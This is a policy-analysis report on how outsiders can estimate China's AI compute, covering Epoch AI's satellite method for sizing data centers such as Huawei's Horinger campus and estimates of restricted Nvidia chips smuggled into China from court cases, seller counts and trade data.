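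Chatbots were unreliable for checking such material that month. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok, the chatbot on X, gave contradictory answers about one AI-made video of a wrecked airport.

Fake pictures are a bigger threat to Oryx, which depends on pictures from strangers, than to the silo researchers, who got theirs directly from the satellite company. Other people could also order new images of the same place.

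### A trial of crowdsourced image analysis

All of these cases became famous because of how they turned out. The Geo4Nonpro project is useful because its organizers chose the sites before they knew what the crowd would find. The James Martin Center ran it from 2016 to 2020 and posted satellite images of suspected weapons sites on a website where users could mark and describe what they saw. Hanham (2016) initially planned to have the center's own experts analyze each site separately, to see whether the crowd did better.

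That would have been close to an ideal test, but *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reported no accuracy score for either group. It did report how much the crowd contributed. The center invited 526 experts, and 237 people joined in the first year. At Barzah, a bombed site in Syria, a single user who claimed to be in high school placed nearly 30 markers. Another Syrian site, Homs, received only one. A set of North Korean missile factories got "a handful", even though the Wall Street Journal had just run a story about them. When the center added radar images of North Korea's nuclear test site, no outside expert had annotated them by the time of the report.

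The crowd's best result came at Shahrud, a missile test site in Iran, where a new user quickly noticed fresh scorch marks, a possible sign of an engine test. The center's staff had narrowed the images to the area inside one crater, which they thought made the marks easier to find. They also noticed that sites with launch pads or other easily recognized objects attracted more users than sites with less obvious features.

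The center's researchers, rather than the crowd, made the project's most important discovery, the Kangson uranium enrichment plant in North Korea. They located it from satellite images and other public information after The Washington Post reported a defector's description of a secret plant. Users of the website labeled its gate, monuments and housing.

Later evidence supports the discovery of an enrichment plant at Kangson. North Korea published photos of a centrifuge hall in September 2024, and analysts matched them to Kangson, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). However, some of those analysts worked at the center that had found the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also treats Kangson as an enrichment site, the Exchange Monitor (2026) reported in September, but the agency has had no inspectors in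 North Korea since 2009 and also relies on satellite images and public information.

*Considerations for the Development and Implementation of Crowdsourcing*, by Horowitz, Gastelum and Swanson, describes how organizers can better measure a crowd's accuracy by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, without telling participants which ones these are. A project tracking AI progress could do this with images of American data centers whose power is on public record, and learn how often its volunteers are wrong before asking them about China.

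### Why some investigations succeeded

The clearest difference between the accurate and inaccurate cases is whether investigators could see what they were making claims about. Eveleth and Lewis saw silo pits, Bellingcat saw a launcher with particular dents, and Oryx requires an image of every loss. Karber's students saw tunnels but made a claim about warheads, and Reddit users saw backpacks but made a claim about bombs.

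Accuracy also depends on whether the claim is about existence or quantity. One good image can show that a silo field exists, but estimating the total number of warheads requires assumptions about many things that no image shows, and an error in any of them changes the result. Analysts can still succeed, as Kristensen's estimate shows, but they need some outside limit on the number, such as the supply of plutonium. Claims that involve no quantity can also be hard to establish, such as who planted the bombs in Boston.

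Expertise in the subject helped, but being able to read Chinese was not enough. The Georgetown students could read Chinese and still trusted bad sources. FAS has advised researchers who study Chinese nuclear forces that fluent Chinese is neither necessary nor sufficient for good work. Kristensen could reject the Kunming base because he knew the size of a DF-31 launcher and what DF-31 bases looked like.

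Checking before publication would probably have prevented the worst errors. A reviewer with Kristensen's knowledge could have found the plutonium problem in an afternoon. Feedback after publication still helps if investigators act on it, as Lewis and Eveleth did when they corrected their construction date, but readers may never see the correction. Kristensen worried that people would remember the headlines about 3,000 warheads and forget the details.

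These cases show that public investigators can make important discoveries, but a handful of cases can't provide a success rate, especially since people tend to remember spectacular successes and disasters. Few people would know about the mistake in the Kunming forum post if Karber's team hadn't repeated it and Kristensen hadn't written about it. There may be hundreds of similar posts for every silo field that an amateur identifies correctly.

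### Which conditions hold for AI?

The conditions are best for large data centers. Construction is visible for months, and anyone can buy another image to check a claim. A data center is still harder to recognize than a silo field, because it can look like a warehouse from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that images cannot show the chips inside.

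Feedback is fastest for published models and slower for Chinese chip production, where analysts have to wait for company accounts.

Estimates of smuggled chips and of China's total compute are more like Karber's problem, because they are claims about the quantity of something analysts can't see. Analysts can still look for a scarce input that limits the total, as Kristensen did. High-bandwidth memory may limit the number of chips made in China, as plutonium limited the number of warheads. It doesn't limit the number of smuggled Nvidia chips, because they arrive with their memory already attached.

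## Can outsiders measure the computing power of China's data centers?

Large data centers are the easiest part of a country's AI effort to see, and Epoch AI has published a full method for estimating how much compute they hold. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies. The evidence gets weaker as Epoch's method moves from a building to an estimate of its compute in H100 equivalents (H100e).

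### From a building to its compute

Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media. It sometimes finds one while looking for another, as when a search for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio also turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When the staff know only the city or county, they look through free images, including those from the European satellite Sentinel-2. These are too coarse to show equipment, but they are recent and show cleared land and new roofs. The staff then buy a sharper image of any likely building.

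Epoch looks for three signs that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row alongside the building
- a substation, which connects the site to the electrical grid

Outsiders can also estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Denain of Epoch said the team often has little direct information about a site's power, so cooling is a very useful clue.

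Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features an analyst can measure from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Counting the fans takes an image with pixels of about 30 cm or less. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

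Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, which is the power its computers use. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has better evidence. At a PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power needs 140 MW in total.

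At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The next formula converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

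The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and memory, while the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore uses 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 MW is enough for about 57,000 such chips. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the site's compute in H100e.

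The analyst needs to know the chip type for both of these last steps. Companies sometimes disclose it, but in most cases Epoch assumes that a new data center contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye used the method on one of the largest data centers in China. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the South and West zones are crowded with cooling equipment. In the North zone, satellite images showed one building with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye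 concluded from the sparse cooling that the North zone probably had no powerful AI chips. If so, an estimate of the number of chips based on building size would have been too high.

Four apparently complete buildings remained, and the cooling model put their combined IT power at 286 MW.

A complete building can still be empty, so the analysts looked for signs of activity. Satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored "ghosts" in the picture. These appeared around several cooling tower fans at Horinger. One image also seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed cars parked outside a building. By August 18, 2026, three of the four buildings had shown signs of operation. The local government announced in September that the fourth had completed an official filing required before opening, and Epoch expects it to be running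 by late December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the IT power now in use at 170 MW, well below the 286 MW for all four Huawei buildings. About 76% of the server racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly in use. Applying that share to the four buildings gives about 216 MW, and subtracting the building that hasn't opened leaves 170 MW.

No image showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. By that reasoning, the first building has mostly Ascend 910C chips and some older 910Bs, and the others have only 910Cs. The operating buildings would then hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Disclosures from Huawei suggest that a 910C equals about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the estimated 81,000 H100e. The 90% confidence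 interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

| Step | Result at Horinger | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Four complete buildings with dense cooling | Seen in satellite images |
| IT power available | 286 MW | Calculated from the cooling equipment |
| Buildings in operation | Three of the four | Inferred from moving fans, vapor and cars |
| Use for AI | Assumed for all four | Inferred from the dense cooling and Huawei documents about the servers |
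| Racks in use | About 76% | Reported for the whole zone, not for Huawei's buildings |
| Chip type | 910C, with some 910B | Inferred from estimated sales and an assumed delay |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | Calculated from everything above |

The rack figure alone could noticeably change the estimate. If Huawei had completely filled its three operating buildings, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100e.

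Cottier and Bye also checked whether the number of chips was plausible, and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, a reasonable share for a flagship site. But the sales total comes from the same estimates they used to infer the chip type, so the check could catch an impossible number of chips but not the wrong type.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on an exact estimate. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has about 14 times the central estimate of Horinger's compute. Even if Horinger had 141,000 H100e, that would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

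### When the chip type is a guess

The chips at Horinger are easy to guess, because Huawei is unlikely to fill its own flagship site with another company's chips. Guessing is harder for a campus that the data center company VNET runs elsewhere in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. It names TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, as the owner and user of the chips, but labels both "speculative". It also assumes that the chips are 910Cs.

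The site could be using different chips, such as Nvidia's H20, which draws 400 watts. With the combined overhead of 1.74, 221 MW would run about 318,000 H20s, but the H20 is so slow that these would come to only 47,000 H100e. If the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 257,000 H100e. The buildings could look the same from above in either case, so a wrong guess about the chip could cause a much larger error than a typical mistake in the power estimate.

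The dates for this site are also partly assumptions. Epoch treats a building as operational three months after its structure is complete. When Epoch updated the entry on October 30, 2026, its latest sharp image was from May 6, when one more building needed only a roof.

### How large are the errors?

Most of what Epoch knows about its errors concerns its power estimates, 80% of which are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. If the same margin applies at Horinger, the four buildings have between about 204 and 400 MW.

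Larger errors are possible. According to Epoch AI, product specifications imply that a unit's capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. An analyst can count a tower's fans but can't tell how fast they are set to turn. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice, apart from an early mistake in Wisconsin, where it applied the formula for evaporative cooling towers to air-cooled condensers.

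Some cooling equipment isn't visible at all. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch expects this design to become less common as AI servers draw more power.

The best protection against error is several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. Epoch settled on 147 MW. An estimate from the cooling model alone would have been much harder to trust.

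Forecasts add another kind of error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, Epoch lists it at 1.1 million, about a fifth less. That is fairly close for a site that was still under construction, but Epoch made both estimates and could draw on the builder's public statements. It often has less evidence for its forecasts about Chinese sites. For example, it dates the next building at Horinger to February 2028 based partly on how long the earlier buildings took.

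### What images add to company announcements

In late 2024, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it was difficult to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replied in its report on tracking data centers that analysts can still use images to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The report's author had worked on Epoch's project, so it isn't independent support for the method, but its two case studies are easy to follow.

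Khazna announced in October 2024 that its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would have 20 halls of 5 MW each and open by the third quarter of 2025. In an April 2025 press release, it said the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel didn't seem to be nearing completion until around August. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but in the same press release the company postponed completion of the initial phase to December 2026. An analyst who relied on the first announcement would have counted the data center's 100 MW over a year too early.

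The other case is the original Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. Another substation was about the same size, so the author inferred that it could supply about as much. The utility's later statements were consistent with this. Epoch's cooling calculations for the site gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

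In Memphis, the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photos from April 2025 showed 35. The company removed some after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about whether outsiders can measure a data center's power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Their doubts about chips still hold, because Epoch has to infer the chips from other evidence.

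### Why China is harder

Online permits for American sites can be very informative. An air quality permit may list each backup generator and its capacity, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* includes regulatory filings in its evidence, but the entries for Horinger and Ulanqab list none. Chinese local governments do publish some useful notices, such as the one about Horinger's fourth building, but these are much less useful than a list of equipment.

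Substations also provide less evidence in China. In the United States they are usually open lots, where an analyst can see the transformers and compare one site with another, as in Memphis. In China a building often covers the substation. An analyst may still be able to identify it by the cables coming out, but its size is a weaker guide to the power it supplies.

Analysts are also less able to observe Chinese sites up close. Epoch sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to check whether a data center is running, but private researchers are unlikely to get permission to fly a drone over a Huawei campus. Satellites that record heat may eventually help. The British company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks it could probably pick out heat from individual buildings.

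When Chinese companies rent data center space, it is hard to tell whose compute an analyst has found. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. ByteDance is private and files no annual report with US regulators. Only two Chinese data center landlords, GDS and VNET, are listed in the United States. They won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026, so an analyst who read all their filings would still miss most of the leases.

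Images also go out of date sooner, because Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in less than a year. A campus could gain a building between two annual images.

### How much of China's capacity have trackers found?

SemiAnalysis introduced a model of China's data centers in September 2026. It covers more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators, with a total capacity of more than 24 GW. Everlyn and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that published estimates of this total differ by a factor of 15.

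The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis leaves out about 20 GW of projects with a completion date and about 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including both would triple its total. High vacancy rates are another problem, because a finished data center may have few computers in it.

The 24 GW also covers data centers of every kind, including many that run websites, company software and ordinary cloud services. SemiAnalysis plans to add AI capacity to the model later. If data centers used all 24 GW to run Huawei chips, as Horinger does, China would have about 11 million H100e, roughly four times ChinaTalk's estimate. So a large national total for data center power is very weak evidence of a large amount of AI compute.

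Epoch's list, by contrast, includes only AI sites, and mostly large ones that opened in 2024 or later. In November 2025 it covered 13 American data centers with about 15% of the world's AI compute, and it now covers an estimated 46%. The 46% depends on a world total drawn from Epoch's own estimates of chip sales, so an error in those estimates would change the percentage even if the data for every site on the list were right.

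Epoch accepts smaller sites from other countries than from the United States, to make its list less lopsided. The estimates for Horinger and Ulanqab total 204,000 H100e, or about 7% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for China. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the Ulanqab site and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. If they are right, most of China's compute is in smaller data centers, which are harder to find.

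### What a volunteer can do

A volunteer can repeat some of this work for very little money. The images of Ajman came from Google Earth and Sentinel-2, which are both free, so anyone could have checked Khazna's announcement.

Measuring power costs more, because the analyst needs sharp images to count fans. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* used one sharp image of Stargate Abilene, bought for $200, confirmed the location by matching marks on the ground with a video of the site, and concluded that following a known site's construction "seems very doable". At that price, the seven images Epoch has of Horinger would cost $1,400. Some providers charge a lot more, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of a recent sharp image between hundreds and several thousand dollars.

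Finding an unknown site this way is harder. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometers. At the $8 per square kilometer the writer paid, sharp images of the whole region would cost more than $9 million, and someone would still have to look through them. Like that writer, the federation's author doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

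Volunteers may be more useful for finding clues about where to look. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, for example, describes the inland cities that are becoming data center clusters, including Wuhu. Someone who reads Chinese could search local news and government notices for construction in those cities and pass the locations to a group that buys images. A professional image analyst writing for the federation warns that newcomers may find the images hard to interpret. It is easy to mistake one type of cooling unit for another, as Epoch did, so a second person needs to check a volunteer's fan count.

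### Small and hidden sites

All of these methods depend on a data center looking different from other buildings, and smaller data centers are harder to tell apart from them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size at which the differences disappear. The estimates assume chips about as efficient as the H100, so 1 MW supports roughly 1,000 H100e. The data center counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

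| Power | Compute | Typical cooling | Comparable facilities worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 335 to 1,325 data centers above this size |
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 kW | 100 H100e | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of other businesses |

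The 10 MW count is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese facilities.

A 10 MW site is still quite conspicuous. It can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower would stand out. A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Its power use doesn't stand out either, because many shops and cold stores use as much around the clock.

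An experiment by Joshua Clymer supports a detection limit of around 10 MW. Clymer's software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one in the sample above 10 MW and none of the four below. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit depends on this one analysis. Analysts with more time, or with secret sources, might do better.

Huawei's chips make data centers somewhat harder to hide because they use more power for the same compute. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 10,000 H100e would take about 21 MW, twice as much as the table assumes. But an operator can divide a large amount of compute among small sites. Thirty-four data centers of 5 MW each would have as much IT power as Horinger now uses, and Clymer's software might miss all of them. Splitting one training run among so many sites would be difficult, but serving users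 from them would be much easier. Trackers who find mainly large sites will therefore underestimate the compute of a country that spreads it out, especially its capacity for inference.

These limits also assume that operators aren't trying to hide their data centers. An operator could generate its own power off the grid or make the cooling look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, which could be as large as Horinger. The number of chips that exist limits how much computing power could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million AI chips Epoch counted worldwide, it could trace 15.7 million to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit is very loose, since a million chips could fill several of the largest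 sites in China.

Underground data centers are the hardest for outsiders to measure. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from their pumps and fans, but someone has to place the sensors near the suspected site, and the operator may be able to dampen the vibration.

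## Can outsiders count the restricted chips that China obtains?

To estimate how many restricted chips China has, analysts must use court cases, news reports and trade records instead of satellite images. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval (CI) of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

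The 660,000 figure comes from two separate calculations. One estimates how many restricted chips are diverted from their declared route or owner, and the other estimates how many are resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two calculations should give about the same total.

### Court cases and news reports

The diversion calculation starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a student with six chips. Two cases make up about 90% of the total.

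| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten others together | under 30,000 | under 30,000 | about 10% |

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, but it gives a specific figure only for the $510 million worth that allegedly arrived in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

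The servers reportedly went to a company in Bangkok. Grunewald notes that they would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Like Kristensen's plutonium calculation, this uses a physical constraint to set an upper limit. It supports part of the allegation by making it unlikely that all the servers stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't show where they went.

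The evidence in the Megaspeed case is weaker. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia servers and rents them out from data centers in Southeast Asia. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, but an Nvidia audit in late 2025 found only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the claim that the missing 50,000 went to China as an allegation, and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them did.

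Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November, according to CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), but that is not a court verdict. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total drops from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100e.

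A newer allegation would raise the total. Two people told The Information that Megaspeed's controlling shareholder had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more than the 157,000 chips on the entire April list. Grunewald says it is unclear how many of the 240,000 are also among Megaspeed's purchases.

Smuggling cases also take a long time to become public. Almost a year passed between the Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 and the charges, so any list of cases is likely to be less complete for recent smuggling.

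### How much smuggling stays hidden?

Epoch AI estimates the total from the alleged cases with two main adjustments. It lowers the alleged number, using a median accuracy of 80%, because some reports are false or exaggerated. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, which has a median of about 25%.

The detection rate matters far more than anything else in the calculation. As an illustration, 282,000 × 0.8 is about 226,000, and dividing that by different detection rates gives these totals:

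| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 280,000 |
| 60% | about 380,000 |
| 25% | about 900,000 |
| 10% | about 2.3 million |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, while varying the accuracy discount across its 90% range, from 61% to 94%, changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5.

Epoch AI's report gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, but a reader who wants to repeat the calculation has to guess which range is correct.

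Epoch AI's own median estimate of diversion is about 530,000 H100e (90% CI 180,000 to 1.6 million). This is well below the 900,000 in the table because Epoch AI also discounts the two largest cases individually. Using the middle of its range for each reduces the alleged total to about 190,000 H100e, and the table's arithmetic then gives about 600,000.

The 25% figure is based partly on detection rates for other crimes. About 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud come to light. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than, for example, drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier shipments. This is plausible for large companies that keep invoices, but less so for someone who sells a few dozen chips a month. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out how much evasion they normally miss, but nobody has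 done anything similar for chips.

Analysts could check chips at random if the chips could report their location. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. With such data, analysts could measure the detection rate instead of borrowing one.

### Counting sellers in China

The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips that year.

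Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. The range is wider for 2025 because fewer reporters counted them that year. For sales per seller, it uses CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the US had banned the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one company sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

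Most of the uncertainty comes from the average number of chips each seller sells. Seventy-five sellers would sell about 15,000 chips a year if they averaged 204 each, and 900,000 if they averaged 12,000. Such extreme averages are unlikely because big and small sellers partly balance out, which Epoch AI's model takes into account. The model then adds the chips that buyers bring in without using these sellers, which it estimates at about 18% of the total. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100e (90% CI 230,000 to 2.3 million).

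Double counting could make this count too high. If one broker sells a server to another, who sells it to a company, both brokers may tell a reporter that they sold it. Some sellers may also advertise chips they don't have. CNAS had the same problem when it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

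### Combining the two results

Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations. Each picks a random value for every uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of totals. Epoch AI then averages the diversion and resale results, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

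| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Averaging the two methods' results narrows the range because a high result from one often offsets a low result from the other. That is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated, but five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the servers in the Financial Times report were also part of the Supermicro case. If one method is wrong and nobody knows which, the range should cover both, making it roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

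### Do three estimates agree?

CNAS and ChinaTalk have also estimated smuggling. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's comparison converts this to 103,000 H100e, which is lower because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older, slower A100s.

| Smuggled compute in H100e (90% CI) | CNAS, June 2025 | ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
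| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | about 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The ranges overlap a great deal, and each median falls within the others' ranges. Epoch AI has a higher median for 2025 than ChinaTalk mainly because it estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled, compared with ChinaTalk's 216,000. It also assumes a faster mix of chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation makes up about half of Epoch AI's 2025 total and a smaller share of ChinaTalk's. The B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

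The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates share data and sources. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure and counted each chip as one H100e, which is why its number is higher than the converted one. Epoch AI took its 2024 seller count and its sales per seller from CNAS. All three rely on the same few news investigations from 2024, and the two later estimates also use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, the other two estimates contain the same error.

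The estimators also know one another's work. Epoch AI thanks Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who made the CNAS estimate, and Aqib Zakaria, who made ChinaTalk's, for feedback on its report. Expert review helps catch mistakes, but it can draw the estimates closer together. The Admiralty code requires independent sources for confirmation, so an analyst using it could not call any of the three estimates "confirmed" by the others.

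One court case shows how sensitive these estimates are to public evidence. Before the Supermicro indictment became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. Afterwards, Zakaria raised the model's lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. The increase reflected new evidence of smuggling that had already happened.

ChinaTalk calculates its range for the two years combined by adding the low ends for each year (17,500 + 176,000) and the high ends (780,000 + 565,000). This is a true 90% range only if both years' errors always go in the same direction by the same degree. Otherwise the range is too wide for the stated probability, although for a subject this uncertain, a range that is too wide is probably safer than one that is too narrow.

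### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. When one country exports goods to another, both usually record the shipment. Juniewicz compared the two countries' records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

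Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because an exporter breaking the rules has a reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs, but the importer has much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs. In October 2026, for example, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Such a shipment would not be counted as servers in Malaysia's statistics.

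The sixfold difference may also have an innocent explanation. Customs services often record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the destination the seller declares. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells them to a company in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The two countries may also put the same machine in different product categories. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January, but neither could explain so large a difference. In addition, many servers contain no restricted chips.

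If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. That would be a substantial part of the 660,000, but analysts can't simply add it to the known cases, because the two may overlap. An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong are large enough to account for the gap.

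Individual shipments are far smaller than these amounts. It would take about 260 shipments like the one Malaysia intercepted to account for $3.2 billion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China in Asian trade data from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million. So either these searches find well under 1% of the trade or most of the gap has another cause. Malaysia's government may soon know more, since a deputy minister said in November 2026 that it would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

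### What Chinese universities buy

Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases, including some that US rules are meant to prevent. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for the Reuters article *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September.

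Other searches have found similar purchases. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had bought restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

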